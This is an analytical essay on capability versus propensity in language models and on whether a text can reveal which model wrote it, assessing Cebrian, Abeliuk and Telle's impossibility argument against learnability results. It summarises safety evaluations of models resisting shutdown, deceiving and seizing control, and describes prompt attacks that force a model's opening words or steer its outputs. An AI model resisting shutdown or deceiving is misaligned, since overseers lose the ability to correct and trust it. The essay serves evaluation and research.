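# What language models can say, what they tend to say, and whether a text reveals which model wrote it

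## What is the difference between what a model can say and what it tends to say?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers fit a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to a very large body of writing, then adjust them in further training so that its answers suit its users. The trained model can write a legal memo, a limerick or a passage in another model's style, but it seldom writes most of these unless prompted.

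Researchers who evaluate AI systems use "capability" for what a model can be made to write and "propensity" for what it usually writes. Safety testers need to know both, because a model that could help with a cyberattack may or may not attempt one. The distinction also matters for authorship. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle argue that if one model can imitate another's style, a text gives no information about which of the two wrote it. Assessing that argument requires defining both terms more exactly, starting with how a model turns a prompt into text.

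### Tokens, sampling and support

A model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text such as short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. It includes the user's message, any earlier conversation, and often a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the company running the service places before the user's words.

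For a given prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities by replacing each score z with e^(z/T) and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to 1. T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. Suppose a user asks how tides work and the vocabulary contains only "Sure", "Tides" and "Great", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At 0.5, they are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so a lower temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token.

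The software then samples: it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

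These products shrink quickly as a text gets longer. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, even though none of its tokens is surprising. Useful statements about a model's behaviour therefore usually describe kinds of text, such as answers that open with "Sure", rather than one exact string.

The support of a model is the set of strings to which it gives a probability above zero. Softmax never turns a finite score into exactly zero, so under plain sampling the support contains every string that can be built from the vocabulary. Common sampling settings shrink the support. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold p, and discards the rest. With p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "Sure" and "Tides" together reach 0.91, so the probability of "Great" drops to zero and the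 other two rise to 0.731 and 0.269. The support for that prompt then contains no answer that opens with "Great".

### Two kinds of claim

When people say that a model can do something, they mean more than that the output is in the model's support, i.e. has a positive probability. Under plain sampling, even a barely trained model gives a positive probability to every mathematical proof ever written, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. A capability claim means that some prompt, however unusual, makes the model produce the relevant kind of output with a probability high enough to matter. Finding one such prompt establishes the claim, but a failed search does not refute it, since the searchers may not have tried the right prompt.

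A propensity claim is about how probable a behaviour is across a stated range of prompts. This overall probability is the average of the behaviour's probabilities under each kind of prompt, weighted by that kind's share of the range. The invented figures below give the probability that each of two models answers with a bulleted list.

| Kind of prompt | Share of the range | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
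| Plain question | 70% | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Request to compare options | 20% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Explicit request for a bulleted list | 10% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Propensity over the whole range | | 0.699 | 0.194 |

Both models are equally capable of producing a bulleted list, since each does so 99 times in 100 when explicitly asked. Their propensities to produce one differ by a factor of more than three. These propensities depend on the range of prompts. They would be identical if the range contained only explicit requests, and would differ by a factor of twelve if it contained only plain questions.

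Real models differ in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes an evaluation of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on prompts related to suicide. All three reliably refused high-risk questions about methods and answered very low-risk factual ones. They differed on questions between these extremes, such as whether to answer directly when asked about the easiest way to buy a firearm in the United States. Presumably all three could have given a direct answer.

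### How evaluators came to use the words

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper to draw this distinction. It separates tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities from tests of whether it has the propensity to use them harmfully, which it calls alignment evaluations. As a rule of thumb, it says developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its training has gone wrong. Developers then need evidence about the model's propensities to show that it will behave as intended. The proposed tests include whether a model resists being shut down, which would be worrying, and whether it resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities, which would be reassuring.

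Later work on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which people can no longer steer or stop an AI system, also paired capability with propensity. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that such scenarios require AI systems that can undermine human control and that actually use those capabilities. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in advanced models, likewise holds that loss of control requires both strong capabilities and propensities to use them to take control.

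Regulators also use these terms. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists fourteen capabilities and ten propensities of general-purpose AI models as possible sources of systemic risk, and it describes propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". Deception appears in both lists, as an ability to deceive and as a tendency to use abilities in harmful ways, such as deceiving. The listed propensities also include discriminatory bias and "hallucinating", or presenting invented material as fact. According to the European Commission, this chapter of the code concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

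None of these texts quantifies a propensity or specifies which prompts to use to measure one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) comes closest to the definitions above. It treats capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, and propensities as those it tends to display in real deployment, with real prompts and safety mechanisms in place. It also reports that the field has no clear consensus on which capabilities and propensities loss of control would require. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds the evidence on capabilities and propensities "scattered and unevenly evaluated".

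### Measuring a propensity

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer what they present as the first formal framework for measuring propensities. They build on item response theory, the statistical method behind many educational tests. It gives every test-taker an ability θ and every question a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

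P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. It passes 0.5 where ability equals difficulty, and the parameter a determines how steeply it rises.

A stronger propensity can make a model perform worse. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. An overcautious agent takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. They measure risk aversion on a scale that runs roughly from −3 (strongly risk-seeking) to +3 (strongly risk-averse). For this question, the probability of success falls to about one half at −3 in one direction and at +1 in the other.

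Every question thus has an interval of acceptable propensity, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and the formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)).

Two corrections depend on the half-width of the interval, r = (u − l)/2. The slope becomes a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, which is steeper for narrow intervals, and the factor A = 1/σ(a′r)² raises the peak to exactly 1 at the midpoint. Without these corrections, a question with a narrow interval would look difficult even for a model whose propensity lies at the interval's centre. For the gamble above, with a = 1, the formula gives a success probability of 1 at θ = −1, 0.90 at 0, 0.54 at +1 and 0.04 at +3. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears and the ordinary capability formula remains, so capability is, on this account, the special case with no upper limit.

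The width of the interval matters as well as its midpoint, because it shows how strong a propensity must be to cause a wrong answer. For example, an agent might have to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight liking for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking is enough. The midpoint alone could not distinguish a question that demands perfect neutrality from one on which the propensity has no effect, because both intervals are centred on zero.

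Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four dimensions: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion against introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. They assembled roughly 350 three-option questions for each and kept them easy so that wrong answers would reflect bias rather than lack of skill. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assigned each question its interval according to a written rubric. Twelve models then answered under eight conditions, one without a system prompt and seven with system prompts that instructed a bias from −3 to +3. The +2 prompt for risk aversion, for instance, told the model to choose the safe option unless the risky one was worth more than twice as much on average. The researchers estimated θ from each pattern of right and wrong answers by maximum likelihood, taking the value that makes the pattern most probable.

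Without a system prompt, the models differed considerably. On colour, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored −0.76, on the blue side, and Meta's small Llama 3.2 scored +1.28, on the red side. On risk, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, close to the reckless end, while a small DeepSeek model scored +1.10. Some of the other default scores are not very reliable. GPT-4o and o1, another OpenAI model, both scored −1.34 on risk, but the fitted curve explains essentially none of the variation in their answers. o1's score of −0.94 on extraversion, which suggests introversion, has a standard error of 1.96.

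The system prompts mostly worked. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and dimension, the correlation between the instructed level and the measured one was 0.9 or higher. Introversion accounts for eight of the eleven exceptions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's correlation of 0.60 on introversion as resistance to the instruction. That seems too strong, because the estimate at level −3 failed, again with a standard error of 1.96, and the measured value rises with each of the other six levels, from −1.94 to +2.30.

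To test whether such measurements help with prediction, the researchers trained classifiers to forecast whether a model would answer a question correctly, first from annotations of the capabilities the question demands and then with the propensity intervals added. On 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable from the passage supplied, adding the interval for ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge) raised accuracy by a little under 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity, adding intervals made no detectable difference when the classifier had already seen other questions from the same benchmark (a gain of 0.0015). When the classifier had never seen the benchmark, adding them raised accuracy by 0.019, with an improvement for ten of twelve models. These effects are small, and the tests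 leave out the leading systems of 2026, but they suggest that propensities carry some information that capability scores don't include.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides rubrics and 8,376 questions covering 28 dimensions, grouped into survival, needs, personality, influence and values. GPT-4o wrote each question to fit a specified interval on the relevant scale, and GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, judged the intervals without seeing the intended ones. The judged and intended intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Exact agreement ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy. Because the same rubrics guided both the writing and the judging, the comparison checks consistency, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to compare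 against. They do not estimate the propensities of any AI system. The battery gives other researchers common scales, but its worth depends on what those scales turn out to predict.

### Does a propensity belong to the model or to the prompt?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues moved GPT-4o's colour preference score from −2.83 to +2.85 by changing only the system prompt. That shift of 5.68 points is larger than the 2.04-point range of all twelve models' default scores on the same dimension. Changing the prompt can therefore make more difference than changing the model, so it is fair to ask what the score measures.

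Leaving out the system prompt is a choice of condition like any other, so it doesn't necessarily reveal a model's true character. Many users of commercial chatbots never encounter that condition, and its results differ from those of the neutral condition. Under a system prompt that instructed no preference about risk, Llama 3.2 measured +1.33, compared with −2.79 with no system prompt, although the curve for the neutral condition fits poorly. GPT-4o's colour preference moved by a full point between the same two conditions, from −0.76 to +0.24, and those curves fit better.

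The prompt alone does not determine a model's propensity either. Given the same mild instruction to favour blue, Llama 3.2 moved to −1.40 while GPT-4o stayed near neutral at +0.13. The prompt was the same, so the difference came from the models, which vary in how far they follow an instruction.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, not a direct measurement of it. They treat a score as the underlying capability plus random noise and systematic shifts caused by the question's phrasing, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. Repeating the identical test does not average out these shifts. To account for phrasing, they propose defining capability as an average over a distribution of natural wordings and stating that assumption openly.

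The same remedy suits propensities. A model in effect assigns a probability distribution over texts to every prompt, and a propensity summarises those distributions for some range of prompts. From here on, "propensity" means a property of the model relative to a stated range of prompts and stated sampling settings. An evaluator must not choose the range by searching for the most extreme result, because a propensity measured that way would be hard to tell from a capability. The European code comes close to allowing this when it defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model's capabilities and propensities so as to measure the full range attainable.

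A stylistic propensity is a model's tendency to use certain words, phrasings, layouts and ways of organising an answer. Examples include the bulleted lists in the table above and the habit of opening with "Sure". Romero-Alvarado and colleagues include stylistic preferences in their definition of propensity, but neither their four dimensions nor the 28 in the battery measure style. Their formula would be hard to apply to style because it needs a correct answer, and neither a paragraph nor a list is more correct unless the user has asked for one of them. Style is better measured by counting how often each feature appears, and which features appear together, over a given range of prompts.

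For style, the natural range is ordinary use, meaning the questions and tasks people send at the provider's usual settings without asking for a particular style. A classifier that tries to recognise a model from its text relies on differences between models over that range. A request to write like another model falls outside it. A successful imitation shows that the model is capable of writing that way, but does not change how it tends to write in ordinary use.

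## Why might a text say nothing about which model wrote it?

Suppose investigators find a disinformation article that reads like Claude's work. If somebody could have prompted ChatGPT to write the same article, its style does not prove that Claude wrote it. Cebrian and Telle (2024) turned this worry into a mathematical argument in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*. Their first version relied on how easy it is to make new variants of a model. A 2025 revision added a pair of models that can write exactly the same texts with different probabilities, and the conclusion that imitation makes a text uninformative. In the journal version, which has the same title, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2026) keep the theorem about this pair and describe attribution in realistic settings as "provably impossible, even with unlimited data".

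### Identification in the limit

The argument uses a framework that E. M. Gold published in 1967, partly to study how a child or a linguist could work out a language from examples. In this framework, a language is a set of strings, without meanings or probabilities. Gold's criterion works like a game between a learner, which is an algorithm, and an adversary. Both are given the list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every string in the language must eventually appear. After each string, the learner names a candidate. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right language for good, whichever language and order the adversary chose. It doesn't have to detect when this has happened.

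Cebrian and Telle illustrate the difficulty with an alphabet that has only the letter x. L₁ contains only x, L₂ contains x and xx, and Lₖ contains every string of at most k letters. The candidates are these capped languages and L∞, which contains strings of every length. A learner could always guess that the cap is the length of the longest string seen so far. That works for every capped language, but if the true language is L∞, the learner will never stop raising its guess.

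No other learner does better. The adversary can repeat x until the learner guesses L₁. The learner must eventually guess it, because an endless run of x is a legitimate presentation of L₁. The adversary then adds xx and repeats the two strings until the learner guesses L₂, then adds xxx, and so on. Every length eventually appears, so the adversary has presented L∞, but the learner has changed its guess infinitely often. If the learner stops changing its guess at some stage, the adversary keeps repeating the same strings, and the learner fails to identify the capped language they form.

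Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a learner can succeed exactly when every candidate language has a tell-tale set, a finite set of its strings that no strictly smaller candidate contains in full. For L₃, the string xxx is enough, because every candidate that contains xxx contains all of L₃. L∞ has no tell-tale set, because if the longest string in a finite set has length k, then Lₖ contains the whole set and is smaller than L∞. Tell-tale sets keep the learner from guessing a language that is too large. If the correct language is L₃ and the learner guesses L∞, no later string will contradict the guess.

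The 2024 version of the paper states Angluin's condition too strictly, since it requires that no other candidate contain the tell-tale set. That would make even the pair L₁ and L₂ unidentifiable, although a learner can guess L₁ until xx appears. The error doesn't affect the impossibility result, which depends only on L∞ having no tell-tale set.

Gold proved that the game cannot be won in general even for the regular languages, which are those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise (see Kleinberg and Mullainathan, *Language Generation in the Limit*, 2024). But he also showed that whether the same languages are learnable can depend on which strings the learner receives and who orders them. Horning's *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969), which surveys Gold's work, reports that learners can identify far richer classes if they also receive strings outside the language, labelled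 as such. Restricting how the adversary may order the strings helps even more.

### Four kinds of candidate class

To apply the game to language models, Cebrian and Telle treat each model's support as its language. An attribution algorithm reads a stream of outputs from one model and, after each output, names the model it takes to be the source. Cebrian and Telle divide the problem by the number of candidates and by whether each candidate is only a set of strings or also assigns them probabilities. They call the sets without probabilities "deterministic", which here doesn't mean that a model gives the same answer every time.

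| | Sets of strings only | Strings with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many candidates | Not identifiable | Not identifiable |
| Finitely many candidates | Identifiable | Not always identifiable |

For infinite classes, the authors argue that fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of texts, can recreate the one-letter example. They assume that a model has an infinite language and that, for any finite set of its outputs, someone can fine-tune a variant that can still produce those outputs but has a strictly smaller language. The original model then corresponds to L∞ and has no tell-tale set. Attaching probabilities doesn't change this result, because the adversary can ignore the probabilities when choosing the order of the outputs.

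The paper describes this assumption as mild, but under plain sampling it is false, because fine-tuning never lowers a string's probability to zero. Top-p sampling could make it true. The impossibility result holds for infinite classes that contain a nested family like the capped languages, but not for every infinite class. For example, if each model could write only one string, and no two models shared a string, a single output would identify the source even among infinitely many models.

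When there are finitely many candidates, we can build a tell-tale set for any language by choosing, for each candidate strictly contained in it, a string from the language that the smaller candidate lacks. If the candidates are L₂, L₅ and L∞, for instance, the string of six x's is a tell-tale set for L∞. Investigators could therefore identify the source from a short list of models if they had unlimited outputs and the models' languages differed.

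### Two models with the same strings

The remaining case, finitely many candidates with probabilities, is the subject of Theorem 7 in the revised paper. It concerns two models that write only strings of x. Writing xⁿ for a string of n x's, their probabilities are

P₁(xⁿ) = 1/2ⁿ − 1/2ⁿ⁺² for odd n, and 1/2ⁿ + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for even n;

P₂(xⁿ) = 1/2ⁿ + 1/2ⁿ⁺² for odd n, and 1/2ⁿ − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for even n.

P₁ and P₂ are both proper probability distributions, because each adds up to 1 over all lengths. Both start from the baseline 1/2ⁿ, which adds up to 2/3 over the odd lengths (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …) and 1/3 over the even ones (1/4 + 1/16 + …). P₁ multiplies the baseline by 3/4 at odd lengths and by 3/2 at even lengths, so its total is 3/4 × 2/3 + 3/2 × 1/3 = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. P₂ multiplies it by 5/4 at odd lengths and by 1/2 at even lengths, so its total is 5/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6 + 1/6 = 1.

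| String | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| xx | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| xxx | 3/32 | 5/32 |
| xxxx | 3/32 | 1/32 |
| All odd lengths | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| All even lengths | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Both models give every string of one or more x's a nonzero probability, so they have the same support. The adversary presents x, xx, xxx and so on, in order of length. Every string in the support appears, so this is a valid presentation of either model. The learner sees the same sequence whichever model is the source, so it makes the same guesses. If the guesses settle on one model, they are wrong when the source is the other. If they never settle, the learner also fails. No algorithm can therefore guarantee the right answer for every order, even with two candidates and endless data.

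### From equal support to "no information"

Cebrian and Telle argue that real language models resemble this pair. They write that prompts can get large models to discuss almost anything, so the differences between models "lie not in what they can say but in what they tend to say". In the terms used here, the models share capabilities and differ in propensities. If a prompt can make one model imitate another's style, they conclude, the mere fact that a certain output appeared gives "no information about which model was behind it".

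An output can rule out a candidate model only if that model could not have written it. If an attacker can find prompts that make every candidate write almost anything, no output rules out any of them. The attacker also decides which outputs to publish, so frequencies in the published texts, such as how often a particular phrase appears, reflect the attacker's choices as well as the model's tendencies. An investigator who knows how the model writes in ordinary use may not know how it writes for this attacker.

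The paper also cites Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result that an algorithm can learn to generate new strings of an unknown language without ever identifying the language, as suggesting a world in which "everyone can generate in the style of everyone else". The result does not support that, because style consists largely of frequencies, and the algorithm doesn't have to match the frequencies of the original source. It only has to produce new strings that belong to the language. A generator for the one-letter pair could meet this requirement by producing ever longer strings of x, without resembling either model.

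### If every model can write everything

Attribution is impossible in the unfavourable finite case because the models have the same support, not because they have probabilities. A learner can ignore the probabilities of models with different supports and identify them by tell-tale sets, exactly as in the favourable finite case. This method fails when the models have the same support, even without probabilities.

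Suppose every candidate model has full support, meaning it can produce any string, as models do under plain sampling if their vocabularies can spell every string. A list of ten models then contains the same language ten times. Angluin's condition holds trivially because no language on the list is smaller than another. A learner can name the right language before seeing any strings, but that doesn't identify which of the ten models is the source. Cebrian and Telle acknowledge that their favourable result requires the models to have distinct output capabilities. That requirement also fails if prompts can make any model write almost anything.

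Labelled examples of strings outside the language would not help either, because a model with full support can produce every string and so has none outside its language. Such examples do help in the one-letter game, where learning that xxxx is not in the language eliminates L∞ and every cap above three.

The impossibility therefore extends beyond the paper's four cases, but it has a simpler explanation. The framework reduces each model to the set of strings it can write, and that set is the same for every model with full support. Similarly, a test that recorded only which words each person has ever used could not distinguish someone who says "whilst" every day from someone who said it once.

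Gold's framework also treats each text as one indivisible string. A long article contains hundreds of choices of word, phrasing and layout, so even a single text shows how often some choices occur. The learner cannot use these frequencies because it can check only whether the article belongs to each model's language, and for models with full support it always does.

### What random samples change

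Cebrian and Telle concede that their proof depends on the adversary's control of the order. If the strings were random draws from the model, they write, "over time one might detect the slight differences in frequencies". This understates how easy detection would be in their own example. Half of model 1's strings have odd length, compared with five-sixths of model 2's, so a learner could guess model 2 whenever more than two-thirds of the strings so far have odd length. By the strong law of large numbers, the observed share converges to the true probability, so the learner's guesses settle on the right model with probability one. After 100 strings, it would guess wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, whichever model was the source.

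The orderly sequence in the proof hardly ever arises by chance. The probability that model 1's first ten strings are x, xx, xxx and so on up to ten x's is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and for model 2 it is even lower.

Horning proved a general result of this kind in 1969. He studied stochastic grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings with a probability attached to each rule, and assumed that the observed strings are independent random draws from one grammar. His learner starts with a prior probability for every grammar in a possibly infinite list. It multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed strings under that grammar, then guesses the grammar with the highest product. Each guess takes a finite search, even if the list is infinite. The learner finds the first grammar that could have produced the observed strings and computes its product. It can then ignore every grammar whose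 prior is lower than that product, because multiplying a prior by a probability can't raise it.

Horning showed that the probability of failing to prefer the right distribution falls below any chosen level as the sample grows. He acknowledged that random sampling allows "all sorts of perverse information sequences", but proved that their combined probability becomes negligible. He called independence the really strong assumption. He thought it almost certainly valid for some uses, such as analysing photographs of particle collisions, and plainly wrong for others.

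Horning's theorem applies to the two models in Theorem 7. Both models can use a grammar with one symbol, S, which turns into x, into xx, or into xx followed by another S. The probabilities of these options are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4 in Model 1, and 5/8, 1/8 and 1/4 in Model 2. The two grammars differ only in these probabilities, and Horning's learner can tell them apart.

The authors call Theorem 7 the first example of identification failure in a finite class of probabilistic languages and say it closes "a long-standing gap in the theory". It may well be the first published example of its exact kind, but it was hardly an open problem. The pair poses no difficulty under Gold's original criterion, because both models have the same language and naming either one counts as correct. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*,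 likewise allow a list of candidates to contain the same language several times and require the learner only to find an index of the right language. The failure appears when the learner must identify a distribution from data that contain no information about frequencies. Horning, who wanted to identify distributions, gave his learner data with that information.

### Random order is not enough

Angluin returned to the subject in 1988 with a version in which the strings are random draws. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises her result as showing that a learner can identify exactly the same collections of languages from random examples as from examples in an order chosen by an adversary. This supports Cebrian and Telle less than it first appears to, because her learner has to identify only a set of strings,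 and the draws may come from any distribution that covers the set. The strings that separate L∞ from L₅ might be so rare that their absence from a very large sample is only weak evidence that the language lacks them.

A learner that knows something about the probabilities can identify the candidates that no learner can always identify in Gold's game. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) showed that a learner can succeed with probability one if it can compute a lower bound on how probable each string is in each language. In the one-letter example, suppose the learner knows that L∞ would produce xⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. After m draws, it compares the length of the longest string so far with a threshold of ½ log₂ m. If the string is longer, the learner guesses L∞. Otherwise it guesses a cap at that string's length. After 1,024 draws the threshold is five, and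 the chance that L∞ has produced nothing longer is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the language does have a cap, the threshold eventually passes it and the guess becomes correct.

Vitányi and Chater (2013), in *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities*, went further by identifying the distribution itself. They allow infinitely many candidates, provided that each has computable probabilities and an algorithm can list either the candidates or everything that is not a candidate. Given independent draws, their algorithm eventually identifies the right distribution with probability one. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) extends the result to a broad class of Markov chains, in which each item may depend on earlier ones. The earlier negative conclusion about infinite classes with probabilities thus also depends on letting an adversary choose the order of the items.

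Which of these results applies to attribution depends on what the investigators know. If they know, or can estimate, how each candidate model writes under the conditions in which the texts arose, their situation resembles the one Horning studied. If they don't know what the prompts were or how the texts were selected, it is closer to the one Angluin studied in 1988, since the texts might follow almost any distribution over the strings the model can write. Cebrian and Telle could therefore make a better argument than the one in their proof. If two models can write the same strings, and the prompts and selection could produce any distribution over those strings, then investigators couldn't tell the models apart even if the published texts were a random sample from the resulting distribution.

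### Does an attack justify the worst case?

The paper, which is about cyberattacks and disinformation, defends Gold's framework as robust against adversaries, and the defence is sound on two points. An attacker has good reason to publish texts that conceal their source, so a method that works only on a random sample of a model's ordinary output gives no guarantee against attacks. Attackers can also limit the evidence by spreading a campaign over many short texts.

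But Gold's adversary is an odd model of an attacker, because it must eventually reveal every string of the language. Cebrian and Telle note that it must produce the tell-tale set at some point. Real attackers publish a finite number of texts and can withhold any that would identify their model. For example, an attacker whose model has the language L∞ could choose to publish only strings of five letters or fewer. The favourable finite result therefore offers less protection against real attackers than the paper implies.

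Gold's adversary is too powerful in another respect, because it can freely choose any order. Real attackers have to obtain the texts from a model, and the texts must also serve their purpose. Suppose somebody who has only model 1 wants a collection of strings with model 2's frequencies. They can keep every odd-length string and a random one in five of the even-length ones. Odd lengths then make up five-sixths of what remains, and the attacker discards only 40% of the output. But if the model delivered its strings in blocks of 100, and the attacker had to keep or discard each block whole, they could keep at most 0.6¹⁰⁰ of the blocks, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, if they wanted an exact match. Selection is therefore practical for short pieces but not for long texts, unless a prompt or an edit can change the frequencies directly.

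The authors also conclude too much from the worst case. Theorem 7 rules out only a method that is certain to succeed for every order of the strings, so a method could still be usually right, and evidence could still favour one model without excluding the other. Their claim that statistical best guesses "inherit the impossibility boundary" therefore does not follow, and it conflicts with their concession about random samples. Much attribution also doesn't involve a determined opponent. For example, a student who pastes a chatbot's answer into an essay usually hasn't tried to match another model's frequencies.

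A text gives no information about which model wrote it only if it is equally probable whichever model the attacker used, after accounting for the possible prompts, selection and editing. Equal support, meaning that the models can produce the same strings, does not ensure this, as the one-letter pair shows. The possibility of imitation does not ensure it either, because imitations may be imperfect and attackers may rarely attempt them. The paper's conclusion requires prompts that can bring one model's probabilities close to another's, which is a much stronger condition than equal support.

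## Can a prompt make a model produce anything another model can?

The answer depends on what "can" means, because arguments about attribution run together three different claims:

- Full support: the model gives every string a probability above zero.
- Reachability: for any given string, some prompt makes the model likely to produce it.
- Distributional match: some prompt makes the model produce every text with the same probability as another model would.

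Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle point out that if two models can both generate every text in a sample, the sample cannot rule out either model. This is always the case when both models have full support, meaning that they give every possible text a nonzero probability. But full support does not show that a text carries no information about its source. Two models would be indistinguishable over many texts only if they produced each text with the same probability, because otherwise some features would appear more often in one model's output than in the other's.

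### Full support and truncated sampling

Softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, so a model under plain sampling could in principle write any string that its vocabulary can spell, after any prompt. The only exception is that software rounds token probabilities below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, because a 32-bit number cannot represent smaller positive values.

Truncated sampling removes full support. Besides top-p sampling, a common form is top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. A text remains possible only if each of its tokens is kept at its step. Suppose each token of another model's text has a 99% chance of being kept, independently of the others. The probability that all 200 tokens of a short article are kept is then 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so most such articles would be impossible under that prompt.

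Greedy decoding is the extreme case of top-k sampling, with k equal to 1. The software always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has only one output. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) note in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a model with full support may still be unable to produce some outputs when it decodes greedily.

An investigator who knew the prompt and the sampling settings could rule out a model if the text contained a token that truncation would have removed. But the prompt is usually unknown, and truncation might not remove that token under a different prompt. The investigator would then need to know whether any prompt could make the model produce the text.

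### Dictating a text

The easiest way to make a model produce a given text is to quote it in the prompt and ask for a copy. Suppose the tokens of a 200-token text have a geometric mean probability of 0.2 under an ordinary prompt. The whole text then has a probability of 0.2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴⁰, so nobody will ever see the model write it by chance. If an instruction to repeat the text raises the mean to 0.999, the probability of a perfect copy is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. For a 2,000-token text it would be about 0.14, so a perfect copy might take several attempts.

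In this sense a model can produce any text that fits in its prompt, as long as it copies accurately and does not refuse. But the prompt already contains the text, so the wording, layout and content come from whoever wrote the prompt or from that person's source. The text is therefore better evidence about them than about the model. In their discussion of safety, Jiang and Haghtalab likewise note that an attacker who makes a model repeat harmful text must already know that text in detail, and learns nothing new from the output.

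A shorter prompt can sometimes do the same job, but it must still contain enough information to pick out the desired text. Any one prompt can give at most one text a probability above one half, so the number of texts that prompts can make this likely cannot exceed the number of prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. If typical 200-token texts each have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰, there must be roughly 10¹⁴⁰ of them for the probabilities to add up to 1. Ten-token prompts can single out only a negligible share of these. Covering them all would take prompts of about 30 tokens even if every prompt selected a different text, which real prompts don't.

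Most prompts dictate much less. Jiang and Haghtalab describe attacks that force a model to begin its answer with a set phrase. If a prompt fixes the first ten tokens of a 200-token answer, the other 190 still depend on the model's probabilities given that opening. The parts of a text that the prompt didn't dictate can therefore carry evidence about the model.

### What short prompts can reach

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure reachability. Its terms come from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems. The experimenter starts with a fixed piece of text and may put up to k tokens of their choice in front of it. The reachable set is every output that some such prompt can produce. The experiments used greedy decoding, so an output counted as reached only if it became the model's top choice.

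The experiments used Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, three openly available models with roughly 7, 40 and 7 billion parameters. The fixed texts were 5,000 snippets from Wikipedia, each 8 to 32 tokens long, and the target was the next token in the article. For each model, a search algorithm found a prompt of at most ten tokens that produced the target for more than 97% of the snippets.

Those targets were fairly easy because the model often already assigns the true next word a high probability. When the targets were the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. When Bhargava and colleagues drew targets evenly from the full ranking, the search reached only 46.43% of them on Falcon-7b. But a low initial rank was not much of an obstacle in itself. Among the tokens the search reached, unlikely ones needed prompts about as long as likely ones, and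 some of the least likely became the top choice with prompts of four tokens or fewer.

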